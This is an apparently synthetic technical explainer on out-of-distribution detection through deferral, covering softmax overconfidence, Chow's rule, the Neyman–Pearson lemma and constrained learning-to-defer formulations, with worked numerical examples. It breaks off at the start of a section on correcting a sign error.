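# Out-of-distribution detection through deferral: making a classifier hand off unfamiliar inputs

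## Classifiers that can pass an input to someone else

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one label from a fixed list. Its developers fit it to labelled examples of one kind of input, such as photographs of food, chest X-rays or social media posts, and it then labels new inputs of that kind. Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs of a kind the examples did not cover. A system can defer on such an input, which means it passes the input to an expert, usually a person, and uses the expert's answer as its own.

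Deferral is needed because an ordinary classifier cannot decline an input. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) note that returning a prediction for every input makes such models useful but is also a drawback. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) give the example of a food classifier whose users upload selfies. Without a way to reject inputs, it labels each face as a dish. This error reflects what they call the closed-world assumption, that inputs in use will come from the same distribution as the training data.

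Inputs from the training distribution, P_in, are in-distribution (ID), and inputs from some other distribution, P_out, are out-of-distribution (OOD). *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) treats the inputs that reach a system in use as a mixture of ID and OOD inputs, in unknown proportions. The classifier is a function h, and h(x) is the label it predicts for input x. A second function, the rejector r, determines whether the classifier answers (r(x) = 0) or the expert does (r(x) = 1). *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) builds its theory on this pair of functions, and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) starts from the same pair.

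Abstention is simpler than deferral because it doesn't model whoever handles the input afterwards. An abstaining classifier declines to answer, and either incurs a fixed penalty for each refusal or has a limit on how many inputs it may refuse.

### Which inputs count as out-of-distribution

P_out can be any distribution other than P_in, so researchers have to define it for each application. They usually divide departures from the training data into semantic shift, where new classes appear, and covariate shift, where known classes look different. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates both with a system used on the road. A bicycle is a semantic shift if the system has no label for it. Night-time brings covariate shift, since the objects are familiar but performance may well drop in the dark.

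Most work on OOD detection aims to detect only new classes. *COOkeD* (2025) explains that a classifier should cope with a known object in a new light or style, so covariate-shifted inputs normally count as ID. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) treats making a model cope with them, known as OOD generalisation, as a separate problem with separate methods. Yang and colleagues allow an exception for high-risk tasks such as medical image classification, where a cautious system should answer only on inputs from exactly the training distribution. The choice of definition affects every later measurement, because deferring a night-time photograph of a known object is a success if covariate-shifted inputs count as OOD, but otherwise a waste of the expert's time.

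New classes also differ in how closely they resemble the old ones. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark suite, classifies inputs from new classes as near OOD if they share the general style of the training data, and as far OOD if they also differ visibly in style. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) gives a common test pair for each. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, the near OOD inputs come from CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes. For a classifier of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs are far OOD. Near OOD inputs tend to be harder to detect, though not for every model and every score.

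### Why a classifier can be confident about them

The last layer of a typical neural classifier computes a score s_y(x) for each label y. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_y(x) = exp(s_y(x)) / Σ_j exp(s_j(x)), with the sum running over the known labels.

These probabilities must add up to one over the known labels, which leaves no probability for "none of these". They also depend only on the gaps between scores. If a classifier of cats and dogs gives an image a score of 5 for cat and 2 for dog, the probability of cat is 95%. Scores of −5 and −8 also give 95%. A picture of an aeroplane, which resembles neither animal, can therefore get a high probability of cat if its cat score is far enough above its dog score. Narasimhan and colleagues attribute this problem to the normalisation. Softmax estimates how probable each label is given that the input belongs to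 one of the known classes, and the aeroplane belongs to none of them.

Ordinary training doesn't correct this, because all the examples come from P_in and the training objective doesn't constrain the scores anywhere else. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that confidence must rise far from the data for a large family of networks, those whose units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and inside each region every score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If almost any input is multiplied by a growing number, it eventually enters one region and never leaves. From then on the gap between the top score and the others grows without limit, so the top softmax probability tends to 1.

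The theorem requires inputs that can grow without bound, and pixel values cannot, so the evidence for images is experimental. In the 2018 tests by Hein and colleagues, a normally trained CIFAR-10 classifier gave its top label an average probability of 0.949 on its own test photographs. The average was 0.764 on CIFAR-100, 0.800 on photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset) and 0.825 on smoothed random noise. The noise, the least recognisable input, therefore drew more confidence than the near OOD photographs in CIFAR-100. The team then retrained the network with noise images in the training set and a penalty for confidence on them. Average confidence fell to 0.100 on noise, the lowest value possible with ten labels, and to 0.327 on house numbers, but only from 0.764 to 0.761 on CIFAR-100. Training on one kind of OOD input therefore need not reduce confidence much on another.

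Later work has not eliminated the problem. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) reports that CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with the standard objective from five random starting points still gave house numbers highly confident labels on some runs. Training on stand-in OOD samples remains a popular countermeasure, but *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) objects that developers usually pick these samples by rules of thumb, which do not target the regions where overconfidence is most likely.

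High confidence on OOD inputs is not inevitable, and even in the 2018 figures average confidence is lower on OOD inputs than on ID ones. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) found that as inputs move away from the training data, a network's predictions often move towards a constant, close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) examined cases where softmax confidence does mislead. Extrapolation caused some of them, but more often the network's final layer represented OOD inputs in much the same way as training data. If that is right, the distant inputs in the theorem are a smaller practical worry than inputs the network represents much like familiar examples. Either way, a low top probability is at best a partial sign that an input is OOD.

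### Three reasons not to answer

A classifier may defer an input because the input is ambiguous, because it is unfamiliar, or because the expert is better at classifying it. These cases need different deferral rules, and a rule that works for one can fail badly on another.

Ambiguity is the oldest concern. In the account of Hendrickx and colleagues, it covers regions where the classes overlap, so that the input does not determine the label, and regions where the type of model is too simple to fit the true pattern. More data will not help in either case. The usual remedy is Chow's rule, for which *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) credits a paper that Chow published in 1970. Let a wrong answer cost 1 and a refusal cost c. Answering with the most probable label has an expected cost of 1 − max_y P_in(y | x), and refusing is cheaper whenever this exceeds c. So the rule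 is:

reject x when max_y P_in(y | x) < 1 − c.

With c = 0.1, the classifier answers only if its top label is at least 90% probable. If the designer has a limit on the share of inputs refused instead of a cost, the problem is called selective classification, and the designer adjusts the threshold to meet that limit. The true probabilities are unknown, so designers usually use the maximum softmax probability instead.

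An input can also be unfamiliar, with little or no counterpart in the training set, because of a broken sensor, an attacker or slow drift in the data. A person may still find its correct label obvious. The relevant quantity is the density ratio, g(x) = P_out(x) / P_in(x), which measures how much more likely x is under the OOD distribution than under the training distribution. The density-ratio test rejects x when g(x) exceeds a threshold τ.

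The case for using this ratio and no other score rests on a theorem from statistics. Neyman and Pearson, in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), considered a test that can fail in two ways, by rejecting a true hypothesis or by accepting a false one. Here the hypothesis is that x came from P_in. Their lemma amounts to this: to catch as much as possible of one distribution while disturbing at most a fixed share of another, threshold the ratio of their densities. In symbols, among all rejectors with P_in(r = 1) ≤ α, the one with the largest P_out(r = 1) has the form

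r(x) = 1 if P_out(x) / P_in(x) > τ, and r(x) = 0 if P_out(x) / P_in(x) < τ,

where τ depends on α. For inputs exactly at the threshold, a random choice uses up whatever remains of the allowance.

An example shows why a rejector should rank inputs by the ratio of their OOD frequency to their ID frequency. Suppose that one type of image makes up 1% of ID inputs and 20% of OOD inputs, a ratio of 20, and a second type makes up 5% of ID inputs and 25% of OOD inputs, a ratio of 5. With α = 5%, the rejector can reject at most 5% of ID inputs. If it rejects all of the second type, it reaches that limit and catches 25% of OOD inputs. If it instead rejects all of the first type and a random four-fifths of the second, it still rejects 5% of ID inputs (1% plus 4%) but catches 40% of OOD inputs (20% plus 20%).

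The lemma has two limits. It concerns error rates and doesn't establish whether the decision on any single input is correct; Neyman and Pearson wanted rules by which "in the long run of experience, we shall not be too often wrong". It also assumes both densities are known, but a designer can write down P_out only by guessing what inputs will turn up.

The remaining reason to hand over an input is that the expert is likely to do better. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) illustrates this with a self-driving car on a winding road. A car that follows a confidence rule hands control to the human as soon as its confidence drops, whereas one that has learned to defer does so only if the human is likely to drive better. An expert may well keep an advantage however much the classifier is trained, because, as Mozannar and Sontag point out, the expert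 can have side information that privacy rules keep from the classifier.

Their rule follows from counting one error whenever the party that answers is wrong. Write Y for the true label and M for the expert's answer. On input x the classifier errs with probability 1 − max_y P(Y = y | x) and the expert with probability 1 − P(M = Y | x). The system makes the fewest errors if, at each x, the party with the smaller probability of error answers:

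defer x when P(M = Y | x) ≥ max_y P(Y = y | x).

If the expert's error is replaced with a constant c, the learning-to-defer rule becomes Chow's rule, except for how ties are handled. With a real expert, either rule can hand off an input that the other leaves with the classifier. Suppose the top label for an X-ray has probability 0.60 and the radiologist is right 55% of the time. Chow's rule with c = 0.1 rejects the X-ray, while the learning-to-defer rule leaves it with the classifier because the radiologist would do worse. If the figures are 0.95 and 99%, Chow's rule lets the classifier answer and the learning-to-defer rule defers. Experts also cost money, so *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) adds a fixed fee to the loss from the expert's mistakes. If a mistake carries the same loss whoever makes it, deferring is worthwhile only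 when the expert's advantage in accuracy is at least as large as the fee.

The learning-to-defer rule does not include the density ratio, and all its probabilities refer to the training distribution. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) describes a chest X-ray classifier that receives a picture of a corgi. If the classifier's top probability for that picture is 0.97 and the system's estimate of the radiologist's accuracy is 0.93, the rule lets the classifier answer. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (Charusaie and Samadi, 2024) accounts for unfamiliar inputs by adding a separate limit on the share of OOD inputs that the classifier may answer.

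## Writing the requirement as a constraint

The limit on OOD inputs turns learning to defer into a constrained optimisation problem. Charusaie and Samadi look for the classifier and rejector that make the combined system most accurate, and they exclude every pair that answers too many OOD inputs without the expert:

maximise P_in(Ŷ = Y) over h and r, subject to P_out(r = 0) ≤ δ.

Ŷ is the system's answer, whether it comes from the expert or the classifier. P_out(r = 0) is the OOD acceptance rate, the share of OOD inputs that the classifier answers. The user chooses the tolerance δ. With δ = 0.05, the classifier may answer at most 5% of OOD inputs. Charusaie and Samadi write the objective more generally as minimizing expected loss, so that mistakes by the classifier and by the expert can carry different losses. Maximizing accuracy is the special case where every mistake carries the same loss.

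The objective, accuracy, is an average over inputs, true labels and expert answers from the training distribution. The constraint uses the OOD acceptance rate, which is an average over P_out and can be calculated without labels or expert answers. OOD inputs therefore affect the solution only through the constraint, which limits how often the classifier answers them but doesn't account for whether the expert answers them correctly.

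A rejector that defers every input satisfies the constraint for any δ, because its OOD acceptance rate is zero. The accuracy objective usually rules this out, since deferring everything loses accuracy on inputs where the classifier beats the expert. But if the expert is at least as accurate as the classifier on every kind of ID input, no policy is more accurate than deferring everything, which makes the classifier useless. The designer then has to account for the expert's time, either with a penalty for each deferral or with a second constraint. Charusaie and Samadi's framework includes an expert budget, P(r = 1) ≤ b, and their method can handle several constraints at once.

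Anyone who implements the constraint from their paper should watch for a slip. To solve the problem, they convert the OOD acceptance rate into an average over the training distribution by weighting each input with the density ratio g(x):

P_out(r = 0) = E_in[ g(x) · 1{r(x) = 0} ],

where 1{r(x) = 0} equals 1 if the classifier answers and 0 otherwise. The appendix derives this with r = 1 in place of r = 0, and the paper's summary of constraints repeats the result. That version limits how many OOD inputs the system may defer, so a rejector that never defers would satisfy it. The statement in the main text, with r = 0, is the right one.

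The user also has to choose P_out. As a simple case, Charusaie and Samadi take P_out to be the training distribution restricted to inputs whose density falls below a cut-off. This needs no OOD data, but the constraint then applies to rare ID inputs, and meeting it guarantees nothing about new kinds of input.

### What each tolerance costs

To illustrate the constraint, suppose every input belongs to one of three types and the rejector sees only the type.

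| Type | Share of ID inputs, P_in | Share of OOD inputs, P_out | Density ratio, g |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.071 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.80 | 16 |

Deferring a type lowers the OOD acceptance rate by that type's P_out and raises the ID deferral rate, P_in(r = 1), by its P_in. The Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that deferring the types with the highest density ratio first keeps the ID deferral rate as low as possible for a given tolerance. Deferring C leaves an OOD acceptance rate of 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20, so a tolerance of 0.20 requires deferring 5% of ID inputs. A tolerance of 0.05 requires deferring B as well, which raises the ID deferral rate to 30%. For a tolerance of 0.01, the classifier can answer only a fifth of type A. The rejector defers the other four-fifths at random, which raises the ID deferral rate to 30% + 56% = 86%.

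Each percentage point taken off the OOD acceptance rate adds 1/g percentage points to the ID deferral rate. The increase is 0.06 points while the rejector is deferring C, 1.7 points for B and 14 points for A. A strict tolerance therefore adds little to the ID deferral rate only if nearly all OOD inputs belong to types that are rare in the training distribution. These increases are minimums because they assume that both distributions are known exactly. A rejector that relies on estimates will usually do worse.

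The tolerance of 0.01 relies on random choices. A rejector that had to treat all type A inputs alike would need to defer all of them, and every other input as well. Charusaie and Samadi also have a computational reason for allowing random choices. They prove that when the set of possible inputs is finite, finding the best non-random classifier and rejector under an expert budget is NP-hard in general.

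Because the constraint is an average, a system can satisfy it while always answering some group of OOD inputs. At δ = 0.20, the rejector defers all OOD inputs of type C and none of types A and B. If the dangerous OOD inputs are of type B, the system meets the tolerance but gives no protection against them. A designer who knows that some OOD inputs are more harmful can give those inputs their own distribution and a stricter tolerance.

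### Other ways to write the requirement

The designer can instead cap ID deferral at α and accept as few OOD inputs as possible. The Neyman–Pearson lemma solves this problem, and Narasimhan and colleagues define OOD detection this way. In the example, a cap of α = 0.05 leads to the same rejector as a tolerance of δ = 0.20. The two versions differ in which rate the user fixes in advance, and therefore in the data they need. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), which proposes a detector of its own, notes that ID data are enough to set a tolerable rate of wrongly flagged ID inputs, but weighing that rate against missed OOD inputs also takes OOD data. A user with no OOD sample can therefore guarantee the ID deferral rate but not δ. Papers also differ in how they define "false positive rate". Narasimhan and colleagues use it for the share of ID inputs rejected, while other authors use it for the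 share of OOD inputs accepted.

Neither version of the problem gives credit for rejecting ID inputs that the classifier would get wrong. Selective classification with OOD detection (SCOD) does, and here Narasimhan and colleagues combine a cost with a cap:

minimise (1 − c) · P_in(h(x) ≠ Y, r = 0) + c · P_out(r = 0), subject to P_use(r = 1) ≤ b.

The cost c lies between 0 and 1, and a value near 1 means almost no tolerance for answered OOD inputs. P_use is the distribution of all inputs that reach the system, of which an unknown share π is OOD. The cap therefore covers ID and OOD rejections together, which makes expert staffing easier to plan.

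The drawback is that the cap doesn't fix the OOD acceptance rate, which rises as OOD inputs become more common. In the running example with b = 0.10 and c = 1, only OOD inputs matter. If 1% of inputs in use are OOD, the best rejector accepts 17% of them. It accepts 36% if the share is 10%, and 81% if the share is 50%, because the OOD inputs use up the allowance. Narasimhan and colleagues suggest that companies may be able to estimate the mix from logs of past inputs, but the estimate is useful only while the mix stays about the same.

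A minimum acceptance rate for ID inputs lets a designer set the rejection threshold from labelled ID data alone, without knowing the share of OOD inputs. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, assign a loss of β to each accepted ID input that the classifier gets wrong and 1 − β to each accepted OOD input. They point out that the user can choose β freely but has no control over the OOD share and probably knows little about it. One of their measures sets the threshold so that the classifier accepts 95% of the ID inputs it labels correctly. The resulting risk still depends on the OOD share because it is an average over all accepted inputs.

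Narasimhan and colleagues object that this floor covers only correctly classified inputs. This matters when an expert handles the rejected inputs, because a deferred input takes up the expert's time whether or not the classifier would have got it right. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, instead set the floor on all ID inputs and, subject to it, minimise a weighted sum of the error rate on accepted ID inputs and the OOD acceptance rate. None of these quantities involves the OOD share. Franc and colleagues consider this a major advantage over a cap on all rejections, because in practice the share is unknown and often changes.

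Their argument is sound for the rejector, but the expert's workload still depends on the share of inputs that are OOD. A rejector that defers type C accepts at least 95% of ID inputs whatever the mix, but it sends the expert 12.5% of all inputs when a tenth of them are OOD and 42.5% when half are. If the share is unknown, a designer can fix either the OOD acceptance rate or the expert's total workload in advance, but generally not both.

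#### Costs, rates and precision

*Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) presents three formulations that make the role of the share of OOD inputs explicit.

The cost-based model has no constraints. The user sets a loss for each kind of ID mistake, for rejecting an ID input, for answering an OOD input and for rejecting an OOD input. The best system has the lowest average loss in use. Franc and colleagues consider these losses hard to set because they often have different physical units. For instance, there is no obvious way to measure a missed tumour and minutes of a radiologist's time on the same scale.

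The average loss also depends on π. Suppose that in the running example the loss is 1 for an answered OOD input, 0.1 for a deferred ID input and 0 for a deferred OOD input, and that the classifier makes no ID mistakes. If 10% of 1,000 inputs are OOD, type B consists of 225 ID inputs and 15 OOD inputs. Answering them gives a total loss of 15 and deferring them gives 22.5, so the system should answer. If half of the inputs are OOD, type B consists of 125 ID inputs and 75 OOD inputs. Answering them gives a total loss of 75 and deferring them gives 12.5, so the system should defer. The loss for each outcome is the same in both cases, but the OOD acceptance rate of the best system falls from 20% to 5%.

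The bounded TPR-FPR model replaces the costs with limits on the true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of ID inputs accepted, and the false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of OOD inputs accepted. The user sets a minimum TPR and a maximum FPR, and the best system makes the fewest errors on the ID inputs it accepts. This model is the closest to Charusaie and Samadi's problem, since it contains the constraint P_out(r = 0) ≤ δ unchanged, and its solution doesn't depend on π. The difference is that Charusaie and Samadi count the expert's mistakes on rejected inputs, while Franc and colleagues leave those inputs out of the error count.

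The bounded precision-recall model keeps the minimum on ID acceptance but limits precision, the share of accepted inputs that are ID:

precision = (1 − π) · P_in(r = 0) / [ (1 − π) · P_in(r = 0) + π · P_out(r = 0) ].

Precision is easy to explain to users, who mostly want to know how far to trust the answers they see. Franc and colleagues recommend it only when π is known. The rejector that defers type C has a precision of 98% if a tenth of inputs are OOD and 83% if half are, so it would meet a 95% requirement only in the first case.

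| Formulation | What the user fixes | Does the solution depend on the OOD share in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint of Charusaie and Samadi | Highest OOD acceptance rate, δ | No |
| Cap on ID deferral | Highest ID deferral rate | No |
| Cost and cap of Narasimhan and colleagues | Cost of answered OOD inputs; highest share of all inputs rejected | Yes |
| 95% threshold of Xia and Bouganis | Relative cost β; share of correctly classified ID inputs accepted | The threshold doesn't, the risk does |
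| ID acceptance floor of Franc and colleagues | Relative cost of answered OOD inputs; lowest ID acceptance rate | No |
| Cost-based model | A loss for every outcome | Yes |
| Bounded TPR-FPR model | Lowest ID acceptance rate; highest OOD acceptance rate | No |
| Bounded precision-recall model | Lowest ID acceptance rate; lowest precision | Yes |

These formulations differ more in the information they require than in the kind of rejector they produce. Narasimhan and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, one objective with two adjustable costs covers a wide range of them, including any cap on a non-negative weighted sum of the four acceptance and rejection rates. A user who doesn't know the OOD share has good reason to prefer a formulation that doesn't require it.

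*Know When to Abstain* (2025) represents every kind of shift with two distributions, one of inputs that the classifier labels correctly and one of inputs that it gets wrong. It doesn't distinguish ID from OOD inputs, so the designer doesn't have to decide whether a night-time photograph counts as OOD. But the approach has no separate quantity for OOD acceptance, so it doesn't suit a user who must show that the classifier answers at most a fraction δ of unfamiliar inputs.

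### When a tolerance and an expert budget conflict

Any tolerance is achievable if the expert's time is unlimited, but a budget rules some out. In the running example, no rejector can have an OOD acceptance rate of 0.05 and defer only 10% of ID inputs, because that tolerance requires deferring at least 30% of them. The lowest OOD acceptance rate possible with a 10% budget is 0.17, which is reached by deferring type C and a fifth of type B.

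In general, let D(δ) be the lowest ID deferral rate that a tolerance permits, so that D(0.20) = 0.05 and D(0.05) = 0.30. A budget b on ID deferrals is compatible with δ only if b ≥ D(δ). If the budget covers all inputs in use, the condition is

b ≥ (1 − π) · D(δ) + π · (1 − δ).

The last term counts the OOD inputs that the expert must take. With δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 36.5% of all inputs if a tenth are OOD and 62.5% if half are. Charusaie and Samadi define their expert budget as an average over the training distribution, so a system that exactly meets a 30% budget under this definition can result in either workload. Staffing plans should therefore use the condition for all inputs.

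Their main theorem also requires the tolerances to lie strictly inside the set of combinations that some random rule can achieve. The example shows why a little slack is useful. With δ = 0.05 and an ID budget of exactly 30%, the only rejector that satisfies both limits is the one that defers B and C. The accuracy objective then has no effect on which inputs the expert sees, and the rejector must defer type B even if the classifier is much better than the expert on those inputs.

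A rejector can also fail to meet a combination of targets because it ranks inputs badly. The 2023 paper by Franc and colleagues illustrates this with artificial data in which each input is a single number. Three ID classes follow overlapping bell curves, and the OOD inputs follow a narrow bell curve centred on one of the classes. The targets were to accept at least 70% of ID inputs and at most 20% of OOD inputs. A rejector that used only the density ratio met both targets, with an error rate of 15.7% on the accepted ID inputs. Another that combined the density ratio with the probability of misclassification also met them and lowered the error rate to 13.3%. A third that used only the probability of misclassification could not meet both targets at any threshold. All three used the same classifier, so the third failed because of how it scored inputs.

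Franc and colleagues advise using the ROC curve, a plot of the ID acceptance rate against the OOD acceptance rate as the threshold varies, to find achievable targets. Plotting it requires a validation sample with both ID and OOD inputs. If the desired point lies beyond the curve, the user can accept a higher δ, pay for more expert time or look for a better score. In the running example, where the density ratio is already exact, a better score would need new information, such as a measurement that separates ID from OOD inputs within type B.

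### Choosing the tolerance

A sensible value of δ depends on how much harm a wrong answer to an OOD input does and how many hours the expert has, though papers on OOD detection often use round figures such as 5%. If N inputs arrive in a month, the classifier answers up to N · π · δ OOD inputs. All of these answers are wrong when the OOD inputs belong to classes the classifier has no label for.

Suppose the example system receives 10,000 inputs a month, 2% of them are OOD, and the expert spends three minutes on each deferred input.

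| Tolerance δ | OOD inputs answered | Inputs deferred | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no deferral) | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 40 | 650 | 33 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 3,130 | 157 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 8,626 | 431 |

Comparing neighbouring rows shows how much expert time it takes to prevent each additional wrong answer. The first 33 hours prevent 160 wrong answers, at about 12 minutes each. Tightening the tolerance from 0.20 to 0.05 prevents 30 more, at about four hours each, and tightening it further to 0.01 prevents another eight, at about 34 hours each. If a wrong answer means that a shopper sees the wrong product, δ = 0.20 is probably strict enough. If preventing a wrong answer is worth a day of an expert's time, 0.05 is justified but 0.01 is not. If a wrong answer could kill someone, even 0.01 may be too loose, and the user should ask whether the classifier should be used on this stream of inputs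 at all.

These figures assume that the expert answers the deferred OOD inputs correctly. They also leave out any difference in accuracy between the expert and the classifier on the deferred ID inputs, which make up most of the expert's work at every tolerance except the one with no deferral. Deferring those inputs raises accuracy where the expert is better than the classifier, which makes a stricter tolerance worth more, and lowers accuracy where the expert is worse.

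The expert's available hours set a lower limit on the tolerance δ. With 100 hours a month, the expert can handle 2,000 inputs, which covers all of type C and just over half of type B, so δ can be no lower than about 0.12. Specifying δ = 0.05 would create a backlog or make the expert rush.

The constraint doesn't depend on the OOD share, but the choice of δ does, so a cautious user should use a high estimate of that share. Someone who can accept ten answered OOD inputs a month needs δ = 0.05 if 2% of the 10,000 inputs are OOD, but δ = 0.02 if 5% are. In the example, lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.02 raises the ID deferral rate from 30% to 72%.

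## Why the constraint leads to deferral of unfamiliar inputs

The tolerance δ limits an average over many inputs, but a rejector decides on one input at a time. A designer can turn the limit into a rule for individual inputs by adding a penalty for answering unfamiliar ones. The rejector then defers an input if the expert is more accurate on it, or if the classifier's advantage is too small to outweigh the penalty.

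### Deriving the rule

Write t(x) = max_y P(Y = y | x) for the probability that the classifier's top label is right, and e(x) = P(M = Y | x) for the probability that the expert is right. Both refer to the training distribution. Let r(x) now be the probability of deferring x, so that it can take any value from 0 to 1. The system's accuracy on ID inputs is

E_in[ (1 − r(x)) · t(x) + r(x) · e(x) ].

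The OOD acceptance rate, rewritten with the density ratio as before, is E_in[ g(x) · (1 − r(x)) ].

The next step replaces the limit with a charge. Choose a number k ≥ 0, the multiplier, and subtract k times the OOD acceptance rate from the accuracy. The result is

E_in[ (1 − r(x)) · (t(x) − k · g(x)) + r(x) · e(x) ].

Each input now contributes a term of its own, which doesn't depend on what happens to any other input. Answering x contributes t(x) − k · g(x), and deferring it contributes e(x). The total is highest if the system takes the better action at every x:

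defer x when e(x) + k · g(x) > t(x).

This rule maximises accuracy minus the charge, whereas the designer wants the highest accuracy within the limit. The rule achieves both if k makes its OOD acceptance rate exactly δ. Any other rule within the limit has an OOD acceptance rate of at most δ, so its charge is no larger. Its accuracy minus its charge is also no higher, because the first rule maximises that difference, so its accuracy can't be higher. If the rule with k = 0 is already within the limit, the designer can leave k at 0.

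The penalty is the same whichever label the classifier gives, so the best classifier still predicts the most probable label. A team can therefore add the deferral rule to a classifier it has already trained, provided that the classifier's probabilities are accurate. Other constraints can change which label the best classifier predicts. Charusaie and Samadi give the example of a limit on how far the rate of positive predictions may differ between two demographic groups. Under that limit, the best classifier applies a different threshold to each group, and the best deferral rule depends on those thresholds, so the designer has to work out both together.

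The advantage t(x) − e(x) is at most 1, so the system defers any input with g(x) above 1/k, however confident the classifier is and however weak the expert. For most inputs, a much smaller g(x) is enough. The classifier's advantage on the picture of a corgi among chest X-rays was 0.04, so with k = 0.01 the system defers the picture if g(x) exceeds 4. This deferral results from the limit on OOD acceptance, not from the radiologist's skill with dogs, since e(x) describes the radiologist's accuracy only on ID inputs.

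With k = 0 the rule is ordinary learning to defer. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) also uses a density ratio for that problem, but a different one from g(x). Its method reweights the training distribution P_in towards inputs on which the classifier does well, does the same for the expert, and defers x if it is relatively more likely under the expert's distribution. P_in(x) cancels in this ratio, so the ratio contains no information about how unfamiliar x is.

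The rule needs t(x) and e(x) separately. Charusaie and Samadi prove that no method can work in general if it marks each training example "defer" when the expert was right and the classifier wrong, and then learns to predict the marks. In one of their examples, the expert is always right and the classifier is right two-thirds of the time. In another, the classifier is right two-thirds of the time and the expert is right only when the classifier is wrong. A third of the training examples are marked "defer" in both cases, but the best policy is always to defer in the first and never to defer in the second.

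### The multiplier as a price

The table below gives the accuracies of the classifier and the expert on each type of ID input in the running example. The last column is (t − e) / g, the value of k at which deferring becomes better than answering.

| Type | Density ratio, g | Classifier accuracy, t | Expert accuracy, e | Rejector defers when k is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.071 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
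| B | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0 (it defers B even without a charge) |
| C | 16 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.003125 |

Without a constraint, the system defers only type B inputs, where the expert is better. Its ID accuracy is 0.70 × 0.98 + 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 93.1%. But it answers all type C inputs, which make up 80% of OOD inputs, and its OOD acceptance rate is 0.85.

To meet δ = 0.05, the system has to defer type C as well. ID accuracy falls to 92.85%, because the classifier was slightly better than the expert on those inputs. Any k between about 0.003 and 0.42 gives this result. Above 0.42 the system defers everything, which lowers the OOD acceptance rate to zero and ID accuracy to 90.75%.

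The multiplier is the accuracy lost for each unit of OOD acceptance removed. Lowering OOD acceptance from 0.85 to 0.05 reduces accuracy by 0.25 percentage points, or 0.003125 points for each point of OOD acceptance removed. Lowering it from 0.05 to zero reduces accuracy by 2.1 points, or 0.42 for each point removed. The multiplier never falls as the tolerance gets stricter, because the system first defers the inputs that lose the least accuracy per unit of OOD acceptance removed.

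In the earlier example of 10,000 inputs a month, of which 2% are OOD, lowering the rate at which the classifier answers OOD inputs from 0.85 to 0.05 prevents 160 such answers and adds about 25 mistakes on ID inputs. Lowering it from 0.05 to zero prevents only ten more answers and adds about 206 mistakes, or about 21 for each answer prevented. Few applications would justify accepting that many extra mistakes.

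The most accurate rejector defers more ID inputs than the tolerance requires. At δ = 0.20, deferring only type C meets the tolerance and defers 5% of ID inputs, but ID accuracy is only 90.35% because the classifier keeps type B. The rule derived above defers all of type B and about four-fifths of type C. Its accuracy is 92.9%, and it sends 29% of ID inputs to the expert. If the expert doesn't have time for that many, the designer needs a second constraint.

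### A theorem for several constraints

Charusaie and Samadi derive the rule from a more general theorem. With L labels, the system has L + 1 possible actions at each input: it can answer with one of the labels or defer. The first vector in the theorem lists the probability that each action gives the right answer:

ψ_0(x) = [ P(Y = 1 | x), …, P(Y = L | x), P(M = Y | x) ].

Each constraint has a vector ψ_i(x) of the same length, which lists how much each action at x adds to the quantity under the limit. For an expert budget it is [0, …, 0, 1], because only deferral uses the expert's time. If the limits leave a little slack, the theorem guarantees multipliers k_1, …, k_m such that the best system that meets every limit exactly takes, at each x, the action with the largest entry in

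ψ_0(x) − k_1 · ψ_1(x) − … − k_m · ψ_m(x).

If no multiplier is negative, this system is also the best of all systems that stay within the limits. A negative multiplier means that using the full allowance would lower accuracy, so the designer should leave some of it unused.

The original Neyman–Pearson lemma is the case with two actions and one constraint. Accepting x adds nothing to either total, while rejecting it adds g(x) to the OOD inputs caught and 1 to the ID inputs lost. Rejection therefore has the larger entry when g(x) > k. Charusaie and Samadi also prove the converse of their own theorem, that every optimal system that meets the limits exactly has this form, except perhaps on a set of inputs with probability zero. A designer can therefore search only among rules of this form without missing a better one.

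With both an OOD tolerance and an expert budget, the system defers x when e(x) + k_1 · g(x) > t(x) + k_2, where k_2 is the penalty for using the expert's time. In the running example, with δ = 0.20 and a budget of 10% of ID inputs, k_1 ≈ 0.0097 and k_2 ≈ 0.106. The expert's 10-point advantage on type B is smaller than k_2, so it no longer justifies deferral by itself. Adding the unfamiliarity term k_1 · g(x) makes the two sides exactly equal for type B, and the system defers about 21% of type B and 96% of type C. ID accuracy is 90.9%, two points below what the same tolerance allows without a budget.

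### Correcting the sign

For the OOD tolerance, the right vector is

[ g(x), …, g(x), 0 ],

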